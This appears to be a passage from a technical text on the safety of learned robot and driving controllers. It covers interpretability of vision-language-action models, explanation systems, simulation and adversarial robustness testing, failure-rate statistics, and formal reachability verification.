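A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and produces a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots. The models in this section have between 450 million and 7 billion weights, and nobody can draw a readable diagram of one.

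At each step, each layer of a neural network controller produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that activations are hard to read because nearly all of them are non-zero nearly all the time, and no single one has a meaning that a person can name. The reason is superposition, which lets a network store more quantities than it has activations by giving each quantity its own direction, a pattern across all the activations.

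A layer with only two numbers might represent "wet road" as (1, 0), "car ahead braking" as (0, 1) and "school bus" as (0.7, 0.7). An engineer who reads (0.7, 0.7) cannot tell whether there is a school bus or both a fairly wet road and a car ahead braking fairly hard.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, trained on recorded activations, that is meant to separate these quantities. Its encoder turns the activations into a code with one entry per feature, and almost all the entries are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its entry and adding the results. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the code sparse, so the autoencoder will represent (0.7, 0.7) with one active feature, "school bus", rather than two. That is usually a sensible interpretation, but it is wrong when the road is wet and the car ahead is braking.

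Once engineers have a direction for a feature, they can try activation steering, which adds a multiple of that direction to the network's activations while the robot is working. If they have interpreted the feature correctly, the robot's behaviour should change accordingly.

Training an autoencoder takes a lot of data, and robot data are scarce, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) works with single neurons. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the activations, and the researchers can translate that vector into a list of the words it makes more likely. They picked neurons whose lists suggested "fast", "slow" or "up", and held 10 or 20 of them at a time at a constant value.

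In simulation, the "fast" neurons made the robot's hand move 28% further on average than the "slow" ones, although in some comparisons the difference was close to zero. Forcing "up" neurons in all layers or only in the late ones raised the hand, but forcing them only in the early layers had little effect.

Results on a real robot arm were mixed. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements, but "high" and "fast" looked much like no intervention at all. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal movements as high and fast. Steering random neurons made little difference, which supports the idea that the meaning of the chosen neurons matters. In the speed test, the researchers computed what each steered version would have done but let the arm carry out only the unsteered movements. The test therefore shows that steering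 changes individual predictions, but not whether a steered arm would finish the job slowly or get stuck halfway. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, mainly on π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, to find out whether its features describe things that occur in many tasks or only parts of particular training recordings. A general feature, such as one for grasping, switches on briefly at the same kind of event in many recordings, while a memorised one tends to stay on through most of a recording and to appear in only a few. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets, fitted a simple classifier to statistics such as how long a feature stays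 on and how many recordings it appears in, and applied it to thousands more features.

| Model and training recordings | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated table-top tasks (LIBERO) | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, varied real-world scenes (DROID) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, ten simulated tasks | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

The comparison between rows is more reliable than the percentages, as Swann and colleagues also say. The percentages depend on a small set of hand-made labels, and the classifier counts some general features as memorised because they are rarely active. A feature for something important but rare, like a school bus with its stop arm out, could easily be counted as memorised. Still, it makes sense that more varied recordings go with more general features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same statistics and adds a third class for features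 that provide evidence about future states or actions, which would be the most useful to an engineer who wants a warning.

Steering two of the general features had clear effects. One is normally active when the gripper is lined up above an object. Turning it up made the robot move to the object and hover there without picking it up. The other is active while the robot carries something to its destination. Turning it up made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the robot ran into a basket and pushed it aside. The tests were closed-loop, but only in simulation and on three tasks per feature. Swann and colleagues add that many features with equally clear meanings had little or no predictable effect when steered.

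### Making a robot follow another task's path

A feature that seems to represent "the soup can" may instead represent the place where the can stood in training, because the two always occurred together. Steering one feature cannot show which it represents. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried a much larger intervention in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study with over 420,000 runs of six controllers. They recorded a model's activations while it successfully did task A, then gave it the scene and instruction for task B and overwrote some of its activations at every step with the ones from A.

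Over 1,968 such runs, π0.5's movements resembled those of task A more than those of task B 99.6% of the time, and it completed task B in only 2.6% of runs. The arm went to where A's objects would have been. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Two other models moved more like task A at least 96% of the time, though the calculation for one of them, X-VLA, leaves out 60% of the steps because the two paths were too similar to tell apart. SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 moved more like task A only 52% and 57% of the time. Neither completed task B in any run, so the intervention reliably prevented task B but did not reliably restore task A's movements.

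The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm, using one task of putting a soft toy in a bowl and another of stacking blocks. When they injected activations from the stacking task, an arm told to move the toy stacked blocks instead in all 26 runs. With activations from the toy task, an arm told to stack blocks moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs. Without injected activations, the arm never did the wrong task. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm with injected activations went to the object's old position in all 50 runs and closed its hand on air, or on the wrong block if one was there.

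Grant and colleagues conclude that these models have learned motor programs tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why they fail when someone moves an object slightly. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. They overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements in π0.5 at every step. Very little happens after those layers except the movement itself, so we would expect the arm to repeat the recorded path. The result does show that these late layers hold positions in the workspace rather than an idea like "the toy". But the unmodified controller went to the moved object, so its earlier layers must have taken the new position into account.

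Behavioural tests give better evidence of rigid behaviour than inspecting the network does. In an earlier benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite, π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time when researchers moved objects slightly, and two older models always failed. Inspection can help researchers decide where to look for the cause, for example in the parts of the network that pass the object's position to the late layers.

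### How inspection misleads

Researchers developed most of these tools for language models. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists seven cautions about applying them to robot models, and finds that these models lack between two and six of the properties the tools depend on. In a language model, all layers write to one shared stream of activations, the network produces each word in a single pass, and a researcher can check the result against a known correct next word. The robot model π0.5 has one part for images and words and another for movements, and it refines each movement over several passes. There is also rarely a single correct movement to check against. This is dangerous because a tool that has stopped measuring what it used to measure still produces plausible numbers, and the engineer gets no error message.

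An inspection tool that works well on one robot model may work less well on another. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues accurately read movement-related features from π0.5 with a simple linear method, but the same features were poorly separated in OpenVLA.

An autoencoder can also score well while losing information the controller needs. Grant and colleagues trained one on π0.5's activations after averaging them over the 50 positions that make up a planned movement. It reproduced over 95% of the variation, which is excellent by the usual measure, but when they put its rebuilt activations back into the model, the robot's success rate fell from 90% to 3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Autoencoders that treated each position separately kept the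 success rate at 81%. Swann and colleagues also used averages for most of their work, but they add a direction to the activations instead of replacing them, so their robots did not fail in this way. Engineers should run the robot with the rebuilt activations before trusting the features.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret as well. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the model. Several features may carry the same information, so the others can compensate when one is removed. If an engineer removes the "school bus" feature and the car still stops for buses, the feature may still contribute to that behaviour. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, warn against assuming that robot models contain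 perfectly separate features. They start from events in the robot's behaviour and look for features that match them, which at least ties each label to something the robot did.

Probably the most common mistake is to assume that a network uses any information found inside it. A simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction each language-capable model had received from the model's late layers, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. It may have recognised the words for the task and ignored "not". Instructions did matter when the scene left the goal open. On one set of such tasks, an empty instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 93% to 6%. In an earlier version of their paper, based on three models, Grant and colleagues claimed that vision completely dominates. They now limit that claim to cases where the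 model can work out the goal from the scene, and report this pattern in four of five models.

Information that the network doesn't use can still be worth monitoring, because an alarm only has to predict failure. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla looked for internal signs that π0.5 was about to fail at a task. The strongest was how confidently a classifier could read the direction of movement from the model's activations. To repair the network, an engineer has to act on the cause of the failure, and that requires an intervention.

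### An explanation system on a real car

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2026), published in *Nature* on 2 September, describes the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional built it to explain a motion planner, the neural network that chooses the car's path. CW-Net scores concepts that people understand, such as "cyclist", and displays them while the car drives. The study found that these explanations helped drivers understand and predict what the car would do.

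*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes the situation the system is meant for, in which a car brakes on a clear road and the person inside cannot tell whether it has detected a hazard or is malfunctioning. Eoin Kenny of MIT told MIT News that real-time data lets people test the system during deployment instead of just wondering why the car stopped.

In one test on a private track, for example, the car stopped, and the driver at first believed that it had taken account of a cyclist. But the score for "cyclist" was low. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but this experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. A backup braking system had stopped the car because the planner was proposing unsafe paths.

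The concept scores in CW-Net directly influence the planning decision. This is an advantage over an explanation fitted from outside, which may not reflect how the planner makes its decisions. The labels could still be wrong, because a score called "cyclist" could also respond to, say, narrow upright shapes at the roadside. An engineer would have to check the labels by changing the scene and the score separately and watching the planned path.

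In this case the low score was correct, and it made the driver more cautious before anyone had found the cause. But the score could not reveal the cause. It would have been just as low if the planner had been able to receive data about cyclists and had missed this one, a fault that would need a quite different remedy. The investigators had to check what the planner was connected to. They also had to examine other components, because one of them had ordered the stop, and even an accurate account of the planner's reasoning could not explain that. The car's behaviour alone would have suggested that the planner could respond to cyclists, because the car stopped for them.

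## Testing robustness by simulation and deliberate disturbance

Inspecting a network can suggest where it will fail, but an engineer also needs to know how the whole car behaves when conditions are not ideal. To measure robustness, she runs the closed loop many times, usually in simulation, and deliberately disturbs it. Unlike a proof over all states, these tests cover only the runs she tries and similar ones.

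### Small disturbances that add up

For example, a controller might brake fully once its radar shows a gap of 34 metres or less. The closing speed is 20 metres per second, the brakes decelerate the vehicle at 8 metres per second squared, and the gap must always exceed 5 metres.

| Disturbance | Gap when braking starts | Smallest gap | Smallest gap minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 m | 9 m | +4 |
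| Radar reads 2 m too long | 32 m | 7 m | +2 |
| Brakes respond 0.1 s late | 32 m | 7 m | +2 |
| Brakes deliver 7.2 instead of 8 | 34 m | 6.2 m | +1.2 |
| All three | 30 m | 2.2 m | −2.8 |

The car passes with any one of these disturbances but fails when all three occur together. Testers often change one thing at a time so that they can easily identify the cause of a failure, but they can miss combinations like this one.

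Disturbances also come in different kinds. Sensor noise varies at random from one reading to the next, so its effects partly cancel out. A worst-case input change may be just as small, but an attacker or a search algorithm chooses it at every step to do the most harm. Weak brakes, a wet road or a heavy load alter the system's physics. Delays make the controller act on a situation that has already changed. Scenes outside the training data, such as a flooded lane or a camera in a new position, are the hardest to test systematically, because nobody can list them all.

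### Turning a requirement into a number

The last column of the table is a score from signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. *TGPO* (2025) traces its time operators to Maler and Nickovic in 2004 and the score to Donzé and Maler in 2010. The building blocks are comparisons such as "gap > 5", which at any moment scores the gap minus 5. A few rules combine them:

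- "Always" takes the lowest score in a stated period.
- "Eventually" takes the highest.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

"The gap always exceeds 5 metres during the first 10 seconds" therefore has the score

ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 10 of (gap(t) − 5).

A positive score means that the run met the requirement, a negative one means that it didn't, and the size is the margin.

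Whether a run passes a test can depend on the exact wording of the requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. In one run, the car reaches 119.6 in that time and meets the requirement with a score of about +0.4, although it exceeds 120 shortly afterwards.

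The gap requirement alone favours a parked car, as a poorly designed reward can, so the engineer should add another requirement, such as "the car arrives within ten minutes". If she joins the two with "and", the combined score is the lower of the two scores. But one is in metres and the other in minutes, so the lower number may not indicate the more serious problem. She has to decide how many metres of gap are worth a minute of delay, or score the requirements separately.

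### Searching for the worst run

Falsification is a search for a run that violates the requirement. The search algorithm picks a starting state and a series of inputs, simulates the run and computes its score ρ, then changes its choices to try to lower ρ. In the car example, weaker brakes lower the score from +4 to +1.2, so the algorithm can try even weaker ones or combine them with a delay. Both runs pass, so a pass/fail result alone would not show that weaker brakes bring the car closer to a violation.

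In the speed-limit example, the algorithm chooses ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. Random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. FReaK, a tool that builds an approximate model of the system and searches that, needed 4.8 simulations on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave the task to a language model, GPT-5 mini, along with the requirement and the names of the inputs. It found a violation in its first simulation every time. (Holding the throttle fully open is enough.)

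The language model came first or joint first on 14 of the 21 requirements tested. It did much worse on the four that involve neural network controllers. It found a violation in every attempt for one of these, in only one of ten attempts for another, and in none for the other two. FReaK succeeded in every attempt on all four, though it was allowed more simulations. A name like "throttle" gives the language model a useful hint about how a car behaves, but probably little information about the unusual behavior of a trained network.

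Finding a violation also doesn't show how likely it is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Some searches include plausibility in the score. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), the tested controller first drives among cars that replay recorded paths. An algorithm then picks a new path for one of those cars, scoring paths by multiplying their plausibility, smoothness and likelihood of causing a collision, so an impossible swerve scores close to zero however dangerous it would be.

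### How many clean runs are enough

If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, this is about 5%, so 1,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3% per run. In general, the limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does. If engineers change the controller because of that failure, they have to start counting again, since the earlier runs tested a different controller.

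A failure rate of one in a million runs may still be too high. If a run is a mile of driving, a fleet that covers two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would fail about twice a week. Deaths are much rarer, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that a system matches human drivers on deaths.

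The calculation also assumes that the engineer draws the runs independently from the conditions she cares about. A thousand runs from ten scenes, with a little noise added each time, may provide hardly more evidence than ten runs. Even independent runs can miss rare failures, so a controller can pass 1,000 of them and still fail formal verification that covers every state.

Estimating a small failure rate takes even more runs than ruling out a large one, because the engineer has to see enough failures to count them. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of a simple count as (1 − p)/(pN), where p is the failure rate and N is the number of runs. If the failure rate is one in a million, estimating it with a typical relative error of 10% takes 100 million runs.

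Importance sampling makes failures more common in simulation, then corrects the estimated failure rate to compensate. Suppose a car meets ice on one trip in 10,000 and fails on half of those trips, a failure rate of 1 in 20,000. In 1,000 ordinary simulated trips, the engineer has about a 5% chance of seeing a failure. If she puts ice on half of the trips instead, about 250 fail. Ice is now 5,000 times too common, so she divides by 5,000 and gets 0.05 failures per 1,000 trips, which is the correct rate. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) tests an algorithm that learns where to sample. In the paper's numerical examples, the algorithm accurately estimated failure rates from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000.

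Another method splits a rare failure into steps. Suppose the gap falls below 15 metres in 1% of runs, below 10 in 1% of those, and below 5, which counts as failure, in 1% of those. The failure rate is then 0.01³, or one in a million. The engineer saves the states in which runs reach 15 metres, starts new runs from them, and does the same at 10 metres, so she needs thousands of runs instead of millions. This works well for failures that develop through near misses, but badly for sudden ones, such as a radar that stops detecting anything.

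Both methods can give a precise but wrong answer. If ice is ten times as common as the engineer assumed, the failures it causes will also be ten times as common as she estimated. If her sampling concentrates on ice and the car also fails in low sun, she may never see the low-sun failures. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) combine searching and estimating in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They fit a fast statistical model to the simulations run so far and use it to predict where the system will fail.

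### Attacks on learned controllers

Worst-case tests can expose weaknesses that random noise of the same size misses. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked the controller of a small wheeled robot on an indoor track without access to the controller's weights. From recordings of safe driving and some practice runs of their own, they trained three models: one to score how unsafe a state looks, one to imitate the controller, and one to predict how the robot moves. At each step, they searched for a small change to the robot's observation that would lead the imitation controller towards an unsafe-looking state, then gave the changed observation to the real controller.

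Under attack, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random changes of the same maximum size, and in all 20 runs without changes. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, but a further test supports the difference between the attack and random changes. With changes up to twice as large, and this time with access to the controller's weights, the attack succeeded in all 9 runs and random noise in none of 9. Fan and colleagues altered the numbers that the robot's software computes from the camera image, rather than attacking the camera itself, so a real attacker would have to break into that software.

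An engineer who monitors only the reward can miss such damage. In a simulated driving task, the attack lowered the average reward by only 4% but raised the number of steps above the speed limit from 0.01 to about 12 per run.

Training with random noise gave little protection. In a task where a simulated car must stay between two boundaries, the attack caused 97 unsafe steps per run with the ordinary controller and 72 with one trained on random noise. The best defence, which trains the controller to keep its actions steady when its observations change slightly, cut the number of unsafe steps to 0.8. But defences of this type can reduce performance, and on a drone task the reward without any attack fell from 1,137 to 553.

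In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera images of two end-to-end driving controllers, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. Blurring every image cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring one image in 11, about twice a second, cut Transfuser's score to 36 but Interfuser's only to 70.

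Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its built-in safety controller, which restricts its actions. These restrictions also made it so slow that it ran out of time on the route when there was no attack. However, all the tests used a single 1,130-metre route, and Interfuser scored higher under some attacks (100) than without one. Small differences between settings may therefore be due to chance.

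In *BadWAM* (2026), robot models under attack often failed through gradual drift, with no single disastrous action. Testing single images would miss much of this, because only a closed-loop test can show such errors building up.

### Robot models in changed scenes

Ordinary disturbances also greatly reduce performance. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on 40 simulated tasks with 22 disturbances, each at three strengths and with five random seeds. There were 93,800 runs, including undisturbed runs for comparison. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. The following table shows how much of its normal success rate a model kept under some of the disturbances.

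| Disturbance | Average | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the camera view blocked | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| Noise in the measured position of the robot's hand | 39% | 29% | 51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2% | 69% |
| Delayed commands | 48% | 42% | 59% |
| Distracting text in the instruction | 49% | 0.4% | 72% |

The average across models does not reliably predict how any one model will perform. Two models almost always failed with distracting text in the instruction, even at the mildest setting, while the other five kept at least about 60% of their normal success. Performance also depends on the strength of the disturbance. With motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its success at the mild setting, 36% at the medium one and 0.5% at the strong one, so testing only mild blur would have missed the near-total failure at the strong setting. Delayed commands did more harm than dropped commands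 in every model.

The overall success rates are not forecasts, because they give all 22 disturbances equal weight, however common each is in practice, and ten of the 22 affect the camera image. Chen and colleagues also applied only one disturbance at a time, so they did not test whether several mild ones together cause a failure, as in the braking example.

Moving the camera tends to lower a model's success rate more than changing the lighting or background does. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found models most sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is an extreme case. Its success rate fell by less than two percentage points with changes in lighting, background or sensor noise, but by 79 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved.

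The problem also occurs on real robots. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot trained on several camera views succeeded in only 5 of 30 trials with a headphone stand when the camera was in a new position. A training method that encourages the same actions from every view raised this to 14. On an easier task with a laptop lid, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

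### When the simulation doesn't match reality

A simulated failure rate applies to the real world only if each run unfolds as it would in reality and each situation occurs about as often as it does there. If the simulated brakes slow the car at 8 metres per second squared but the real ones manage only 6.5, the controller that brakes at 34 metres needs 30.8 metres on the road to match speeds and comes within 3.2 metres of the car ahead. It violates the 5-metre requirement in every real run at that closing speed, even if it has completed three million clean runs in simulation.

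According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, a simulator that is too forgiving gives engineers false confidence, while one that is too harsh raises false alarms, so they waste time on faults that the real car doesn't have. They reviewed 235 studies of the mismatch between simulation and reality in automated driving and found that only 61 used more than one family of measures, such as sensor accuracy and vehicle dynamics.

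To find the source of the mismatch between simulation and reality, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a modular and an end-to-end controller on a small car with a camera and a laser sensor. They drove it around indoor tracks with obstacles, then repeated the tests in full simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and with the real car receiving real sensor data that included virtual obstacles. Runs varied less in full simulation than in reality. Using the real car made the movement more realistic, but differences in sensor data affected its behaviour more, and combining real images with virtual obstacles came closest to reality. The results may differ for a full-size car in rain or low sun.

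Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator suitable for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. They found lighting and shadows particularly expensive or difficult to reproduce.

Even a simulator that ranks controllers correctly can get their failure rates badly wrong. *SimFoundry* (2026) compares robot models in the real world and in a simulation built from it. When the robots stacked dishes, π0 succeeded in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones, π0.5 in 100% and 64%, and GR00T N1.6 in 40% and 0%. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is 0.88, but it comes from only three models, and no engineer could have read the real rates from the simulated ones. Here the simulator underestimated success. The correlation would be just as high if the real and simulated rates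 were swapped, but the simulator would then overestimate success, which is much more dangerous.

Engineers can correct for the difference between simulation and reality by running some of the same tests in both. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines 60 of these paired tests with up to 700 additional simulations. The pairs show how far the simulator is off, and the additional simulations make the estimate of real performance more precise. When real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.59, this reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that when the correlation was low, the additional simulations brought no improvement over real trials alone.

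A model that matched the environment during testing can also stop matching it later, when the car moves to a new city or the season changes. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use data from the new environment to calculate the probability that their old model still covers it. Their guarantee has two levels, for example 95% confidence that the model covers the new environment and, if it does, a 99% chance that a run is safe. They tried this on a simulated route-following task and a simple hill-climbing task for a car.

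### What to record

An engineer needs to be able to reproduce a failure before she can fix it. For the failed run in the braking example, a useful record would include the controller and simulator versions, the time step of 0.1 seconds, the random seed and the starting gap of 60 metres. It would also include the disturbances (a radar error of +2 metres, a delay of 0.1 seconds and brakes at 7.2), the requirement and the score of −2.8. Finally, it would give the time of the smallest gap, 4.3 seconds into the run, and all the states and actions up to that point, so that she could work backwards from there to the mistake.

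The tester should also record the runs without failures, because she needs them to calculate a failure rate. She should pair each disturbed run with an undisturbed run that has the same task and seed, as Chen and colleagues did in their tests. For driving, *Fail2Drive* (2026) similarly pairs each unfamiliar scene with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, so that any difference in the result comes from the change in the scene. She should also note which parts of the test were real and which were simulated. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues list six parts to check: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, localisation, the vehicle's movement, and the computer that runs the driving software.

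After changing the controller, the engineer reruns both the cases that failed and those that passed. Some simulators give different results even with the same seed, so she may have to repeat each case several times before she can attribute an improvement to the change. Once she has used a set of cases to improve the controller, passing them is weak evidence about its failure rate, and she needs fresh runs to estimate it. She also has to repeat the search for worst-case disturbances, because the earlier search exploited the old controller's weaknesses and the new controller may have different ones.

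## Proving that the closed loop stays safe

Even three million simulated runs without a failure leave untested states between the tested ones. Formal verification covers those states with a mathematical proof, usually produced by software, that a stated property holds for every case in a stated set, so there is no failure rate to estimate within that set.

### The network alone and the whole loop

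The simplest proofs, called open-loop, are about the network alone. They show that for every input in a given set, the output lies in a given range. For example, an engineer might prove that the network brakes with full force whenever the closing speed is 20 metres per second and the gap is 24.5 metres or less. A car with this property can still crash every time, because it needs 25 metres to avoid hitting the car ahead and the controller may not brake until the gap is 24.5 metres.

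It would be more useful for her to prove the same property for gaps of 28 metres or less, which she could do. But the 28-metre figure is calculated from the brakes and the time between decisions, and a proof about the network alone doesn't cover that calculation. The three-leaf tree crashed for a similar reason, although each leaf did what its designer wrote.

A closed-loop proof covers the controller and the physics together. It shows that no run starting from a specified set of initial states ever enters the unsafe set.

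### One step of reachability analysis

Reachability analysis tries to prove that the closed loop never reaches an unsafe state. Computing the exact set of reachable states is usually impossible, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state and may contain others. If this set contains no unsafe states, the closed loop cannot reach one.

Suppose the engineer knows that the gap is between 60 and 62 metres and the closing speed is between 10 and 10.2 metres per second. Together, these ranges form a box of states.

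She first bounds the network's output over the whole box. The crudest way is to push ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose the closing speed v is between 10 and 10.2, one neuron computes 2v, another computes v, and a third subtracts the second from the first. The true result is v, so it also lies between 10 and 10.2. But subtracting the range 10 to 10.2 from the range 20 to 20.4 gives 9.8 to 10.4, three times as wide, because the calculation treats the two neurons as unrelated.

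*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tighter method, linear bound propagation. It carries formulas in the original inputs instead of ranges, so 2v − v simplifies to v. It loses precision only where the network is nonlinear. In many networks this happens at ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If a ReLU's input x ranges from −1 to 3, the method encloses the output between two straight lines, the upper one being 0.75 × (x + 1). At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows values up to 0.75.

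Suppose this gives a braking rate between 1 and 2 metres per second squared. The engineer then pushes the box through the physics for one step of 0.5 seconds:

new gap = gap − 0.5 × closing speed + 0.125 × braking

new closing speed = closing speed − 0.5 × braking

The new gap is smallest, at 60 − 5.1 + 0.125 = 55.025 metres, when the old gap is shortest, the closing speed is highest and the braking is weakest. The largest new gap is 62 − 5 + 0.25 = 57.25 metres. The new closing speed is between 10 − 1 = 9 and 10.2 − 0.5 = 9.7 metres per second.

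Finally, she compares the new box with the unsafe set. Every gap in the box is above 55 metres, so this step is safe. She also has to cover the half second between the two decisions. Here the gap shrinks throughout, so it is smallest at the end, which she has already checked. When the physics is more complicated, the tools compute a second set for the time in between. She then repeats the procedure from the new box.

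### Why the box widens, and how splitting it helps

After one step, the range of gaps has grown from 2 metres to 2.225 and the range of closing speeds from 0.2 metres per second to 0.7. Some of this growth is real, because cars that brake differently drift apart, but the rest comes from the method. Suppose the network brakes at 2 metres per second squared when the gap is 60 metres, at 1 when it is 62 metres, and proportionally in between. A car that starts at 60 metres then has a closing speed of at most 9.2 metres per second after the first step. But the new box includes a gap of 55.025 metres with a closing speed of 9.7, a combination no car can reach.

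Such impossible states cause false alarms. For simplicity, this example assumes that each car holds its first braking rate until the speeds match, and that the gap must never fall below 8.5 metres. The worst real case is a car that starts at 62 metres with a closing speed of 10.2 and brakes at 1. It closes 10.2²/2 = 52 metres before the speeds match, which leaves a gap of 10 metres. If the tool tracks only the range of braking rates, from 1 to 2, it must also cover the impossible case of a car that starts at 60 metres with the same closing speed and brakes at 1. That car's gap would shrink to 8 metres, so the tool cannot prove the requirement, although every real car meets it.

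The remedy is to split the box and analyse the pieces separately. If the engineer cuts it at 61 metres, braking in the nearer half is at least 1.5, so stopping takes at most 34.7 metres and leaves at least 25. Braking in the farther half may be only 1, but the starting distance is at least 61 metres, which leaves at least 9, so both halves pass. Splitting also tightens the bounds on the network. If a cut separates the states where a ReLU's input is negative from those where it is positive, the unit is linear in each piece and the method loses no precision on it. Li and colleagues say that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

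Another remedy is to replace boxes with shapes that have slanted or curved sides, which can record that the nearer cars are also the slower ones. The lookup-table controllers described earlier choose one fixed action for each small cell of states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cuts boxes along the edges of these cells, so each piece has a single known action and there is no need to bound a network.

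If a proof fails, the engineer still doesn't know whether the controller is unsafe or the over-approximation was too loose. She can split further, or search for a real run that violates the requirement. (A failed proof can also show where to repair the controller.)

### Safe for five seconds or for all time

Analysing ten steps of half a second proves safety for only five seconds. To prove it for all time, the engineer looks for a set of states that the closed loop maps into itself. Suppose a controller should hold the car's own speed at 30 metres per second. At one step the speed may be anything from 29 to 31, and the analysis gives 29.2 to 30.8 for the next. The second range lies inside the first, so the speed stays within the second range at every later step. If none of the sets computed up to then contains an unsafe state, the car will always be safe.

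Kresse and colleagues use this test, and their analysis stops as soon as the new boxes all lie inside the previous ones. As before, loose bounds can make the test fail. If they gave a range of 28.9 to 30.8, the test would fail even for a car whose speed was settling.

### Certificates

Instead of following the boxes from step to step, an engineer can propose a safe set at the start and check that a single step never leaves it. A barrier function B describes such a set by giving every state a number. It has to meet three conditions:

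- B is zero or more in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or more now, it is zero or more at the next step.

Together these mean that the loop can never reach an unsafe state. For a closing car whose brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared and whose gap must not fall below 5 metres, a suitable function is

B = gap − 5 − v²/16.

At a gap of 34 metres and a closing speed of 20, B is 34 − 5 − 25 = 4. Full braking keeps it there. One second later the gap is 18 metres, the closing speed is 12, and B is 18 − 5 − 9 = 4. Each tenth of a second without braking at 20 metres per second lowers B by 2. So the engineer only has to prove that the network brakes fully whenever anything less would take B below zero at the next decision. This covers a drive of any length. (A barrier function can also serve as a filter while the car is driving.)

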